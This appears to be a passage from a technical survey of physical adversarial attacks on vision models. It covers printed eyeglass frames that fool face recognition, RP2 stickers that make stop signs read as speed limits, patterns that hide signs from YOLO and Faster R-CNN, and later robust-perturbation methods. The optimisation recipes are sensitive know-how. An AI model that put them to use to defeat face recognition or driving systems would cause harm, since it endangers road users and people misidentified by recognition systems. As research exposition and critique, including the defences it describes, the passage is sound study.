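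Part of RP2's method comes from an earlier attack on face recognition, which required patterns that an office printer could reproduce and a camera could pick up.

### Printed eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass fronts on glossy paper and attached them to real frames. They wanted to make a face-recognition network misidentify the wearer, either as anyone else or as one particular person.

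They first let the attack change the whole face in an image file. It succeeded every time, with an average change of 1.7 steps out of 255. But when they printed and scanned a pattern, the colours were off by 22.9 steps on average, so a change that faint was unlikely to work on a real face. They therefore confined the pattern to the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the picture, and allowed strong colours there.

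Because people move their heads, the researchers collected a set of photographs $X$ of each wearer and looked for one pattern $r$ that worked on every photograph. At each step they also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees. EOT later applied the same kind of averaging to a much wider range of views.

They added two penalties to the objective. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

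$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}.$$

A row of eight pixels, four with the value 0 and four with the value 1, has a total variation of 7 if the values alternate and 1 if all the zeros come first. A norm gives both rows the same score because it ignores the order of the pixels. If a camera averages each pair of neighbours, the alternating row becomes a uniform 0.5, while the other row keeps its edge. Penalising total variation therefore favours patterns that survive a loss of detail. Sharif and colleagues also wanted smooth patterns because they look more natural.

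The second penalty is the non-printability score (NPS), which measures how far a colour is from those the printer can produce. For a pixel of colour $\hat{p}$ and a set $P$ of printable colours, the score is

$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|,$$

and the score of a pattern is the sum over its pixels. If the printer could produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.2 would score $0 \times 0.6 = 0$. A pixel of 0.5 would score $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, and a pure white pixel $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. A single exact match brings the whole product to zero.

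To find the printable colours, the researchers printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to 30 representative ones. A colour that the printer can produce but that isn't among the 30 still gets a positive score, so the NPS only approximates the printer's range. The full objective for impersonating a person $c_t$ was

$$\min_r \; \sum_{x \in X} \text{loss}(x + r, c_t) + \kappa_1 \, TV(r) + \kappa_2 \, NPS(r),$$

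where $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the weight of each penalty.

Three of the researchers wore the frames in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera. They tested two networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. When the aim was to be misidentified as anyone else, the attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of the photographs. The 80% came from a wearer who needed larger frames, which covered 10% of the picture. For impersonation, they tried six pairs of wearer and target, and the attack succeeded in at least 87% of the photographs for four pairs and about 16% for the other two. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) later reported eyeglass frames that were more robust and less conspicuous.

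### Photographs of a real sign

RP2 keeps the NPS and applies the averaging to a road sign. Its objective is

$$\min_\delta \; \lambda \|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V} \, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)), \, y^*\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $f_\theta$ is the classifier and $y^*$ is the wrong label the attacker has chosen. The loss $J$ measures how far the classifier's output is from $y^*$, so lowering it makes that label more likely. The first term keeps the pattern small, and $\lambda$ sets that term's weight. In RP2 the NPS is a sum over the distinct colours in the pattern, so each colour counts once, however many pixels have it.

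The average runs over $X^V$, a distribution of pictures of the sign. To sample from it, Eykholt and colleagues photographed the sign from different distances and angles and in different light. They then used software to crop the photographs at random, change the brightness and apply spatial transformations.

At each step, the mask $M_x$, a grid of ones and zeros, removes any part of the pattern outside the permitted area of the sign. The alignment function $T_i$ then fits what remains to the sign in photograph $i$. For example, if the sign is rotated in that photograph, $T_i$ rotates the pattern by the same amount. The algorithm adds the fitted pattern to the photograph, computes the loss and adjusts $\delta$ to lower the average loss over the sampled pictures.

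Real photographs record effects that a simple simulation leaves out, and Eykholt and colleagues thought synthetic changes alone might miss some of these. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues objected that the method requires taking and processing many photographs for every new object. They also saw no clear way to extend it to solid objects, where the mapping from surface to picture is more complicated than for a flat sign.

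The RP2 experiments don't compare patterns made with and without real photographs, so they don show whether the photographs help. When the same team later attacked a detector, they generated rotations and positions in software because aligning the pattern with real photographs would have added too much complexity.

### Choosing where the stickers go

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that an attack's success depended on the mask's position. They guessed that a classifier relies on some parts of a sign more than others and looked for the weak areas in two steps.

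In the first step, the mask covers the whole sign and the size penalty is the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes. In the second, the attacker places a smaller mask over the areas where the first pattern was concentrated and computes a new pattern with the $L_2$ norm as the penalty, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A two-pixel example shows why the first step uses $L_1$. Suppose that changing the pixels by $a$ and $b$ raises the target label's score by $3a + b$. If the $L_1$ norm may not exceed 1, the best change is $(1, 0)$, which alters only the first pixel. With the same limit on the $L_2$ norm, the best change is about $(0.95, 0.32)$, which alters both. The $L_1$ norm therefore produces a sparse pattern that marks the most sensitive places, and the $L_2$ norm then spreads the change over the area of the sticker.

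A person still chooses the mask's final shape. Eykholt and colleagues made one mask shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE", as a vandal might write them, and another as a few rectangles of black and white abstract art. The lettering was less effective, and they suggest its shape may not have matched the sign's weak areas well.

### Matching colours or tolerating errors

Sharif and colleagues also corrected for the printer's colour errors when they printed the frames. They used the photographed palette to build a map $m$ from the colour they requested to the colour the printer produced. For each colour $p$ in the pattern, they requested the colour $\tilde{p}$ that minimised $|p - m(\tilde{p})|$. For example, if a request for 0.6 comes out as 0.5, an attacker who wants 0.5 requests 0.6.

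A map of this kind works only if the printer makes the same error each time. The turtle's designers used a 3D printer whose errors varied, so they had EOT sample random colour errors instead. With the ranges they chose, a requested value of 0.5 could come out anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, even before any change in lighting, and the pattern had to work across that range.

The NPS limits the attacker to fewer colours, while EOT's tolerance usually requires a larger perturbation, as a wider distribution of transformations generally does. The two methods can be used together, as in RP2, which penalises unprintable colours and also varies the brightness of its training pictures. Its abstract stickers used only black and white, which probably made colour matching easier still.

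### From the laboratory to the road

Researchers had no standard test for physical perturbations in 2017, so Eykholt and colleagues proposed one with two stages. The first uses photographs from fixed positions. If $c^{d,g}$ is a photograph of the unaltered sign from distance $d$ and angle $g$, and $A(c^{d,g})$ is the matching photograph of the altered sign, the success rate is

$$\frac{\sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(A(c^{d,g})) = y^* \text{ and } f_\theta(c^{d,g}) = y\}}{\sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(c^{d,g}) = y\}},$$

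where $y$ is the correct label and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A photograph counts only if the classifier gets the unaltered sign right from the same position, so the formula leaves out errors that the distance or angle would have caused anyway.

The 15 camera positions were between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) from the sign. The largest viewing angle was 60° at 5 feet, 30° at 10 feet, and 15° at 15 and 20 feet. From 25 feet onwards, the camera faced the sign directly.

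For the second stage, they fixed a phone to a car and drove straight towards the sign from about 250 feet away, at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame, assuming that a real car would also skip frames and take a majority vote. Using every fifteenth frame made no significant difference.

They trained two classifiers and gave the attacker white-box access to both. LISA-CNN learned 17 kinds of American road sign and was 91% accurate on its test images. GTSRB-CNN learned German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. The success rates below count only cases where the classifier gave the wrong label that the attacker had chosen.

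| Pattern | Classifier | Target label | 15 fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like lettering | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black-and-white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black-and-white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
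| Altered arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | not reported |

Each test used only 15 photographs, so a single photograph changes the result by almost 7 percentage points. Some of the successes were narrow. For the sign with black-and-white stickers, photographed at 5 feet and 45°, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The stickers shaped like lettering failed only at short range, in four of the five photographs from 5 feet and one of the three from 10 feet.

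The method also worked on everyday objects with Inception v3, the classifier that had mislabeled the turtle. A sticker on a microwave made the classifier label it a phone in 9 of 10 photographs, taken from 2 to 20 feet away. A sticker on a coffee mug produced the target label, "cash machine", in 10 of 14 photographs and other wrong labels in the remaining 4.

### A cropped sign is an easier target

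Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues had criticised this step in October 2017 for hiding changes of distance and slant.

They also pointed to the size of the classifier's input. Each crop was shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker might need to change fewer pixels than with the YOLO detector, which uses at least 64 by 64 for every prediction. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which cropping removes.

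Lu and colleagues also found the RP2 result puzzling for a theoretical reason. If a pattern works as the distance and two viewing angles vary, the network must make a separate error for each combination of the three. They asked why a network's errors would be organised so neatly around changes of viewpoint. Training on many views of each sign might explain it, but they thought it more likely that the close crop had removed the changes of viewpoint before the classifier received the picture.

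Eykholt and colleagues repeated part of their test with random crops that still contained most of the sign. The black-and-white stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, down from 100% and 80%. Careful cropping had therefore inflated these rates, but the stickers still caused a wrong label of some kind in 90% of cases on LISA-CNN and 100% on GTSRB-CNN. Fooling a classifier on random crops is still easier than fooling a detector, because each crop is guaranteed to be mostly sign.

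In *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017), the RP2 team announced that a new version of their algorithm could mislead YOLO. They did not reveal the algorithm, and their supporting video showed only a short-range indoor test. Two studies in 2018 provided better evidence.

### A stop sign that a detector labels as a person

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN. This detector first proposes regions of the picture that may contain an object, and then classifies each region and adjusts its box. Several proposals of different sizes can cover one sign, so the attack has to change the label in all of them. Chen and colleagues used EOT with this objective:

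$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X, \, t \sim T}\left[\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i(M_t(x'), y')\right] + c \, \|\tanh(x') - x_o\|_2^2.$$

The operation $M_t$ shifts, rotates and rescales the altered sign and pastes it onto a background $x$. The sum averages the loss for the target label $y'$ over the $m$ proposed regions. The last term keeps the altered sign close to the original $x_o$, and $\tanh$ keeps every pixel value within the valid range.

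Faster R-CNN discards overlapping region proposals using a rule that has no usable gradient. So at each step, the researchers ran the first stage normally, treated the surviving proposals as fixed, and computed the gradient only through the second stage.

They made two versions of each pattern, a conspicuous one with a smaller $c$ and a less conspicuous one with a larger $c$. They photographed printed signs indoors from the same 15 combinations of distance and angle as in the RP2 tests. A targeted attack succeeded if the chosen label had the highest confidence of any detection. An untargeted attack succeeded if the top label was anything other than "stop sign", or if the detector found nothing with at least 30% confidence.

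| Target label | Conspicuous: target | Conspicuous: any error | Less conspicuous: target | Less conspicuous: any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 87% | 93% | 13% | 13% |
| Sports ball | 40% | 93% | 27% | 53% |
| None chosen | – | 73% | – | 53% |

The less conspicuous patterns lost much of their effect, and the "person" pattern lost most of it. Up to 15 feet, the detector usually labelled the conspicuous "sports ball" sign as a cake. It usually gave the intended label only from 20 feet onwards. All the patterns failed at 60°, which Chen and colleagues explain by saying that their distribution of transformations did not include the distortion of a slanted view.

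Their success rule was lenient in that it ignored a second, less confident detection of the same sign. For the conspicuous "person" pattern, Faster R-CNN still detected a stop sign with at least 30% confidence in 3 of the 15 photographs, but only one of these is counted as a failure in the table.

For the road test, the researchers set up a real stop sign beside each of the conspicuous signs in a car park. They filmed the pair while driving towards it from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 miles per hour, and ran the detector on every frame. The detector found the real sign in all 1,217 frames from the three videos, but recognised an altered sign as a stop sign in only one. The real sign was in the same frames, so distance and poor light cannot explain the difference.

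In most frames, however, the altered sign went undetected. The detector labelled the "person" sign as a person in 47% of frames and the "sports ball" sign as a ball in 36%. The videos are therefore much stronger evidence that the patterns hid the stop sign than that they produced a chosen label. The videos show only one approach to each sign, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the 1,217 frames amount to far fewer independent tests.

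The patterns transferred unevenly to seven other detectors. With the "person" pattern, three detectors found a stop sign in at most 4 of the 15 indoor photographs, while the other four found one in at least 11. The untargeted pattern hardly transferred, since all seven detectors found a stop sign in at least 12 photographs.

### Making the sign disappear

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted RP2 to YOLO v2. This detector divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes in each, or 1,805 in total. To hide a stop sign, the attack has to bring its probability below the detection threshold in every box. The researchers therefore minimised the largest of these probabilities:

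$$J_d(x, y) = \max_{s, b} P(s, b, y, f_\theta(x)),$$

where $P$ is the probability that YOLO assigns to the label $y$, here "stop sign", in box $b$ of cell $s$.

Their first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, much as Lu and colleagues had predicted. They fixed this by placing and rotating the sign at random during the optimisation. They also replaced the norm in RP2 with total variation, using a slightly different formula. With $q$ for the masked pattern $M_x \cdot \delta$, it is

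$$TV(q) = \sum_{i,j} \big( |q_{i,j} - q_{i+1,j}| + |q_{i,j} - q_{i,j+1}| \big).$$

If a pixel differs from its two neighbours by 3 and 4, this version adds 7 to the total, while the version by Sharif and colleagues adds 5. The norm had produced patterns so pixelated that they lost effect as the camera moved away. Smoother patterns worked at greater distances.

The researchers made a poster that covered the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers for its top and bottom. They filmed each one, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign left the picture, and counted the frames in which the detector found no stop sign. They also ran the videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used in the optimisation.

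| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The stickers were least effective when part of the sign, including a sticker, was outside the picture. Poor light, long distances and sharp angles also defeated the attack, because the camera then captured only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering. The researchers suggested that an attack in these conditions would have to change those larger features, for example by adding attachments that alter the sign's outline.

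These rates are harder to interpret than those from the car park. Eykholt and colleagues give no count for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way, so some of the missed detections may be errors YOLO would have made anyway. Their version of Faster R-CNN also reported a sign only when it was at least 80% confident, whereas Chen and colleagues counted any detection above 30%. With the higher threshold, a pattern can count as hiding the sign when it only lowers the detector's confidence.

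They also designed a sticker to make YOLO detect a stop sign where there was none. Copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall produced false detections in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. All the videos were filmed from within 10 feet.

The two detector studies answer the objection that the RP2 signs worked only because the images were cropped closely around them. Both studies tested a detector on its own, so they don't show what a complete driving system would do.

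### How visible the patterns were

Anyone could see that these signs had been altered. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) explains that attacks on detectors need changes large enough for a camera to capture, and that any addition stands out on a road sign's plain surface.

Chen and colleagues changed only the red area of the sign and left the white lettering intact so that people could still read it. They called their patterns "overt" and thought a person would probably notice them. With the "sports ball" pattern, part of the sign looks like a painted baseball or tennis ball, so the detector's answer is less strange than the success rate makes it seem.

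Eykholt and colleagues wanted their patterns to be inconspicuous. They reasoned that people are used to graffiti on road signs and ignore it, and they designed the stickers and posters they used against detectors to look like graffiti or odd lighting. None of these teams tested the idea on observers, but later researchers who disguised their changes as wear did.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes the RP2 signs as "far from subtle" and questions why an attacker would bother with them. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes less skill, and the designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway. But a bag also hides the sign from human drivers, who may report it. They can still read a sign with stickers, so it could stay in place longer.

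## A printed test of 1,000 images: invariant gradients and worst-case losses

EOT and RP2 both optimize a pattern's average effect over sampled views. Each view requires one gradient computation at every step, and the attack can fail in some views even when the average is good. Several later methods are instead designed to make the loss transform-invariant, meaning that its value changes little under rotation, scaling, shifting or a change of light. One approach approximates the average without sampling, and another replaces it with the worst case.

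### One gradient instead of many

Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, tried to remove the sampling. They considered only some affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel: shifts, rotations and uniform changes of size. They left out shear, which slants an image, because they assumed that the camera is far away and moves only slightly.

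They start from EOT's average for an untargeted attack. Write $F_a$ for a transformation and $g(z)$ for the gradient of the loss at picture $z$. The gradient of the average loss is then

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_a[J(F_a(x), y)] = \mathbb{E}_a\big[F_a^{-1}\big(g(F_a(x))\big)\big].$$

Here $F_a^{-1}$ maps each gradient back to line up with the original image. As in any use of EOT, each transformation needs its own pass through the network.

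Xiang and colleagues then assume that $g(F_a(x)) \approx g(x)$, so that the gradient at the original picture can stand in for the gradient at the transformed one. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[F_a^{-1}(g(x))\big].$$

Now a single pass through the network is enough. The attacker computes $g(x)$ once and averages shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of it.

For shifts, this average is a convolution, a weighted average that slides across the image. Suppose the image stays in place half the time, moves one pixel left a quarter of the time, and moves one pixel right the other quarter. A row of gradient values 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 becomes 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. A row that alternates between 4 and −4 becomes zero everywhere except at its ends. The averaging removes fine alternating detail, which a printer and camera would probably have destroyed anyway.

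Rotation and scaling need one more step, which is to put the image on a polar grid, where each pixel's position is its distance from the centre and its angle. Rotating the image adds the same angle to every pixel, which is a shift on this grid. Enlarging the image moves each pixel outwards in proportion to its distance from the centre. Xiang and colleagues treat this as a shift too, but that is only approximately right, because a shift moves every pixel by the same amount. A 10% enlargement moves a pixel that is 20 units from the centre by 2 units, and one that is 100 units away by 10.

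The complete estimator is

$$\hat{G} = P^{-1}\big(\Lambda_q * P(\Lambda_t * g(x))\big),$$

where $P$ converts to the polar grid, $P^{-1}$ converts back, $*$ is convolution, and $\Lambda_t$ and $\Lambda_q$ hold the weights for shifts and for rotation with scaling. The weights follow a bell curve, so large transformations count for less. An attacker can use $\hat{G}$ in place of the ordinary gradient in any gradient-based method, including the fast gradient sign method.

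The paper also bounds the error of the approximation. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $c_1$ times the change in the image, and the transformations change the image by at most $c_2$ on average. The error is then at most $c_1 c_2$. If the true and estimated gradients both have length at least $c_3$, the cosine of the angle between them is at least

$$1 - \frac{(c_1 c_2)^2}{2c_3^2}.$$

A cosine of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. If $c_1 c_2$ is half of $c_3$, the cosine is at least 0.875, but if it is twice $c_3$, the bound is −1, which every cosine satisfies. The analysis gives no values for these constants, and Xiang and colleagues concede that common networks don't strictly meet the smoothness condition. The bound makes the method plausible for small transformations, but experiments are needed to show whether it works for a rotation of 30°.

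### What the estimator saves

EOT ran for 50 steps with 50 samples per step, or 2,500 gradient computations per image. The new method ran for 10 steps with one gradient computation per step. On the same graphics card, EOT took 56,580 seconds (almost 16 hours) for 1,000 images, and the new method took 566 seconds (less than 10 minutes).

This 99% saving depends on the settings. Part of it comes from taking fewer steps, and 50 samples per step may have been more than EOT needed. Gao and colleagues later found that one sample per step was often enough in their tests of randomised defences.

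The software tests used Inception v3 with white-box access, 1,000 images and a norm bound of 16. The test images were rotated by up to 30°, rescaled to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their size and shifted by up to 20 pixels. The best version, AI-DIM, combines the estimator with the diverse input method (DIM), which randomly resizes and pads the image at most steps. Counting any error as success, the average success rates were these:

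| Method | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 (black-box) | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 77.9% | 51.4% | 14.8% |
| AI-DIM | 94.0% | 87.1% | 69.5% |

Xiang and colleagues report an improvement over EOT of 35.5 percentage points on average across the three networks, and of 16 points on the network under attack.

EOT also did surprisingly badly here, misleading Inception v3 on 82.3% of unrotated images, while DIM without the estimator misled it on 100%. Since DIM draws a new random resizing at most steps, it is close to EOT with one sample per step. Under rotation alone, adding the estimator to DIM changed its success on Inception v3 by less than 1 point. The estimator helped much more when the images were also half their original size and shifted by 20 pixels, raising success from 70.7% to 90.0%.

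The estimator can also weaken an attack in the original view. With the one-step fast method, it lowered the success rate on untransformed images from 79.9% to 63.2%. Similarly, in the two-pixel example, the pattern that worked best on average had less effect in the normal view.

### The printed test

Xiang and colleagues then printed the 1,000 adversarial images and photographed them at three combinations of rotation and scale. They limited rotation to 15° because printing and lighting already make the pictures harder to classify. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy on the photographs, so a lower number means a stronger attack. TI-DIM is an earlier method that averages the gradient only over shifts.

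| Rotation and scale | EOT | DIM | TI-DIM | AI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, full size | 24.3% | 11.8% | 10.7% | 10.5% |
| 5°, 90% size | 21.6% | 12.7% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| 15°, 80% size | 18.0% | 15.3% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The test has no photographs of unaltered prints for comparison, so these figures are not attack success rates. Kurakin and colleagues had found that the same classifier mislabelled at least a fifth of such photographs even when they were taken nearly straight on. As the rotation increased, accuracy fell from 10.5% to 5.6% under AI-DIM and also fell under EOT, but smaller, rotated pictures may be harder to recognise even without a perturbation.

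Comparisons within a row are safer. At 15°, the classifier correctly labelled 124 fewer images in 1,000 under AI-DIM than under EOT. AI-DIM's advantage over TI-DIM was only 2, 30 and 20 images in the three settings. Most of the improvement over DIM at 15° therefore came from averaging over shifts rather than from the polar step. The averaging also smooths the pattern, so better survival in print could explain part of the result.

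The test didn't include slanted views or deliberate changes of lighting, but it was far larger than the earlier tests of one or two printed objects. It supports the idea that a single averaged gradient can replace many samples when the camera moves only a little.

### When the average picks the wrong pattern

The other problem is that a pattern with a good average can still fail in some views, and computing the average faster doesn't solve this. Suppose an attacker tests two patterns from three views each and has to choose one. The table shows the probability that the model assigns to the target label.

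| Pattern | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Mean log-probability | Worst log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 | −0.312 | −0.916 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.357 | −0.357 |

EOT selects A because its mean is higher, whereas a worst-case objective selects B. If the model chooses the target label only when its probability is above 0.5, A fails in the third view and B works in all three.

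The logarithm penalises A for its weak view, but B would score better under EOT only if A's probability in the third view fell below about 0.35.

In *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022) used the worst-case objective in an attack they called maxima over transformation (MaxOT). They attacked classifiers of point clouds. A point cloud is a list of positions on an object's surface, typically measured by a 3D scanner, so the attack changes the object's shape but not its colours.

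The attacker starts with a mesh $\mathcal{M}$, a surface made of triangles, and looks for an altered mesh $\mathcal{M}'$ that the classifier gives the target label $y^*$:

$$\min_{\mathcal{M}'} \left[\, \max_{T^* \subset T} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \in T^*} \, L\big(t(S(\mathcal{M}')), \, y^*\big) + \beta \, R(\mathcal{M}', \mathcal{M}) \right].$$

$S$ samples points from the surface, and $L$ is low when the classifier chooses the target label. The inner maximisation finds a set $T^*$ of transformations under which the attack does worst, and the outer minimisation changes the shape to improve the attack under those transformations. $R$ penalises visible distortion, mainly by keeping the surface's curvature close to the original, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

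Miao and colleagues use a set of high-loss transformations because the loss has many separate peaks, and lowering one can leave the others in place. The set must have a fixed size because the average loss over several transformations can't exceed the loss for the worst of them. If the size could vary, maximising the average would always reduce the set to that one transformation.

The search for each bad transformation has two stages. The first chooses a starting point by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to decide where to search. The model, a Gaussian process, predicts the loss for untried transformations and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm picks a point with a high expected improvement over the worst loss found so far, which favours regions where the predicted loss is high or very uncertain. In the second stage, it follows the gradient uphill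 from that point, adjusting parameters such as the rotation angles to weaken the attack further. The losses measured along the way improve the Gaussian process for the next search.

Under rotation, the targeted success rates on three classifiers were as follows:

| Method | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 76.20% | 74.28% | 65.72% |
| MaxOT with random starting points | 80.59% | 81.09% | 70.25% |
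| MaxOT with Bayesian optimisation | 82.50% | 84.14% | 72.40% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from the worst-case objective and the rest from better starting points. MaxOT and EOT distorted the shapes by almost the same amount, so greater distortion doesn't explain MaxOT's better results.

But robustness to rotation required larger changes. Without rotation, the same attack had a 98.45% success rate on PointNet with a Chamfer distance of 0.0031. This distance measures how far the points of one cloud lie from the nearest points of the other. With rotation, the distance rose to 0.0074 for both EOT and MaxOT, and their success rates were still lower.

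Miao and colleagues 3D-printed 50 objects made with MaxOT and the 50 matching objects made with EOT, then scanned them. PointNet gave the target label in 80.12% of cases for MaxOT and 72.36% for EOT, both close to the software results. But the difference between the methods is about four objects in 50, which is weak evidence that MaxOT is better in print. The test also provides little evidence about cameras, because printed colours and shadows don't affect a classifier that receives only positions.

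### How many transformations are enough

It may be enough for an attacker to succeed under a large share of the possible transformations and to know how accurate the estimate of that share is. This aim is less demanding than succeeding in the worst view. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) takes this approach with universal perturbations, which use a single pattern for all images.

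Their example is a transparent sticker on a camera lens. The transformation $\tau$ then acts only on the sticker's pattern $u$, for instance by rotating it or changing its contrast. The model receives $x + \tau(u)$, where $x$ is the original image. In the turtle experiment, by contrast, the pattern and the object moved together.

Xu and Singh measure success in two steps. They first fix a transformation and count the share of images whose label changes. They then ask how often, over random transformations, that share exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, which they set at 60%. Call the true probability $p$ and the estimate from $n$ random transformations $\hat{p}_n$. If

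$$n \geq \frac{1}{2\psi^2} \ln\frac{2}{\phi},$$

then the estimate is within $\psi$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \phi$. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula gives $200 \times \ln 40 \approx 737.8$, so 738 samples are enough. The number doesn't depend on the size of the image.

Their algorithm draws that many transformations for each batch of images and keeps adjusting the pattern until the estimated success reaches the required level. The gradient steps still use an average, as in EOT.

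The guarantee applies only to the chosen set of images and requires a well-defined probability distribution over the altered patterns. Xu and Singh claim it for random noise but say they have none for rotation and similar changes. Even where the guarantee holds, a pattern that works under 95% of transformations may fail completely under the other 5%.

The method nevertheless did well in software. On ImageNet with Inception v3, the researchers tested each pattern under 738 random transformations and counted those under which it worked on more than 60% of images. For rotations of up to 20°, the method met that threshold under 93.2% of transformations, compared with 69.9% for ordinary gradient descent over random transformations and 0% for a standard universal perturbation. With five kinds of transformation combined, the figures were 86.4%, 63.1% and 0%.

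However, gradient descent ran four times as fast. When Xu and Singh limited their method to the same computing time, its result fell to 72.9% for rotation, only 3 points ahead of gradient descent, and to 72.0% for the combined transformations, 9 points ahead. Running gradient descent for longer didn't close the gap, because its performance levelled off.

Xu and Singh also tested patterns under conditions missing from the optimisation. A pattern optimised for fog worked under 95.2% of fog effects but only 3.9% of JPEG compressions. Another pattern, optimised over generic changes of colour, position and image frequency, worked under 78.8% of fog effects and 73.3% of JPEG compressions. A broad mixture can therefore help when the attacker doesn't know the conditions, but it is less effective in conditions that the attacker could have predicted. They had no equipment for printing high-resolution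 transparent stickers, so these vision results come only from software.

### Can a fixed pattern ever be enough?

Sun, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Embodied Adversarial Attack*, object to preparing a pattern in advance. They argue that a real road presents more combinations of distance, angle and weather than any list of sampled transformations includes, and that a finished pattern can't adjust to a new one.

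In principle, an attacker who can adapt always does at least as well as one who can't. If $s(\delta, t)$ is the success of pattern $\delta$ under condition $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\max_\delta s(\delta, t)\right] \geq \max_\delta \mathbb{E}_t\left[s(\delta, t)\right],$$

because the adaptive attacker could choose the same pattern every time. In the two-pixel example, the best fixed change raised the target score by 0.2 in each view. An attacker who knew whether the camera had swapped the pixels could raise it by 0.4 every time.

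Sun and colleagues simulated an attack of this kind with a beam of light on a traffic sign. A camera near the sign observes the approaching car, and a small network estimates how the sign appears from the car's position. A second network, trained with reinforcement learning, then sets the angle, width and colour of the beam. Selecting a beam took an average of 0.13 to 0.22 seconds.

They compared this with a single beam optimised by EOT, on three classifiers that neither attack had used in training. Counting any wrong label as success, the results were:

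| Sign | Fixed beam with EOT | Adaptive beam |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 13%, 21%, 46% | 65%, 73%, 67% |
| Speed limit 60 | 35%, 9%, 10% | 63%, 48%, 39% |
| Speed limit 90 | 28%, 11%, 26% | 52%, 49%, 45% |
| Stop | 1%, 0%, 33% | 39%, 16%, 42% |

Each cell lists the three classifiers in the same order. The average was 19% for the fixed beam and 50% for the adaptive one.

This comparison puts fixed patterns at a disadvantage. A beam has only a few adjustable properties, while a printed pattern can vary from pixel to pixel, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to make a single beam work everywhere. They also gave EOT only a tenth of the training data. Eykholt and colleagues' black-and-white stickers never changed, yet they produced the chosen label in over 80% of frames filmed from a moving car. That was an easier white-box test on cropped signs, but it shows that a fixed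 pattern can work over a substantial range of distances.

All the results for the adaptive beam come from CARLA, a driving simulator, with one route of 100 frames for each sign. A real version would have to cope with daylight, delays and errors in locating the car. It would also need powered equipment beside the road, which is easier to discover than a sticker.

### Training on the worst views

Developers can use the minimax idea for defence by training a classifier on the views that it finds hardest. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, did this for small rotations and shifts of flat images. One version of their objective is

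$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x' \in G(X)} \ell(f(x'), Y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in G(X)} \|f(X) - f(x')\|_2^2\right],$$

where $G(X)$ contains the rotated and shifted versions of image $X$. The first term penalises a wrong answer on the worst version. The second is a penalty for giving different scores to different versions of the same image, and it is zero only when the scores don't change at all.

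Training against norm-bounded perturbations often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Yang and colleagues proved that this need not happen for rotations and shifts. If every rotated or shifted version of an image has the same correct label, a classifier can give them all the same label without losing accuracy. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any such classifier.

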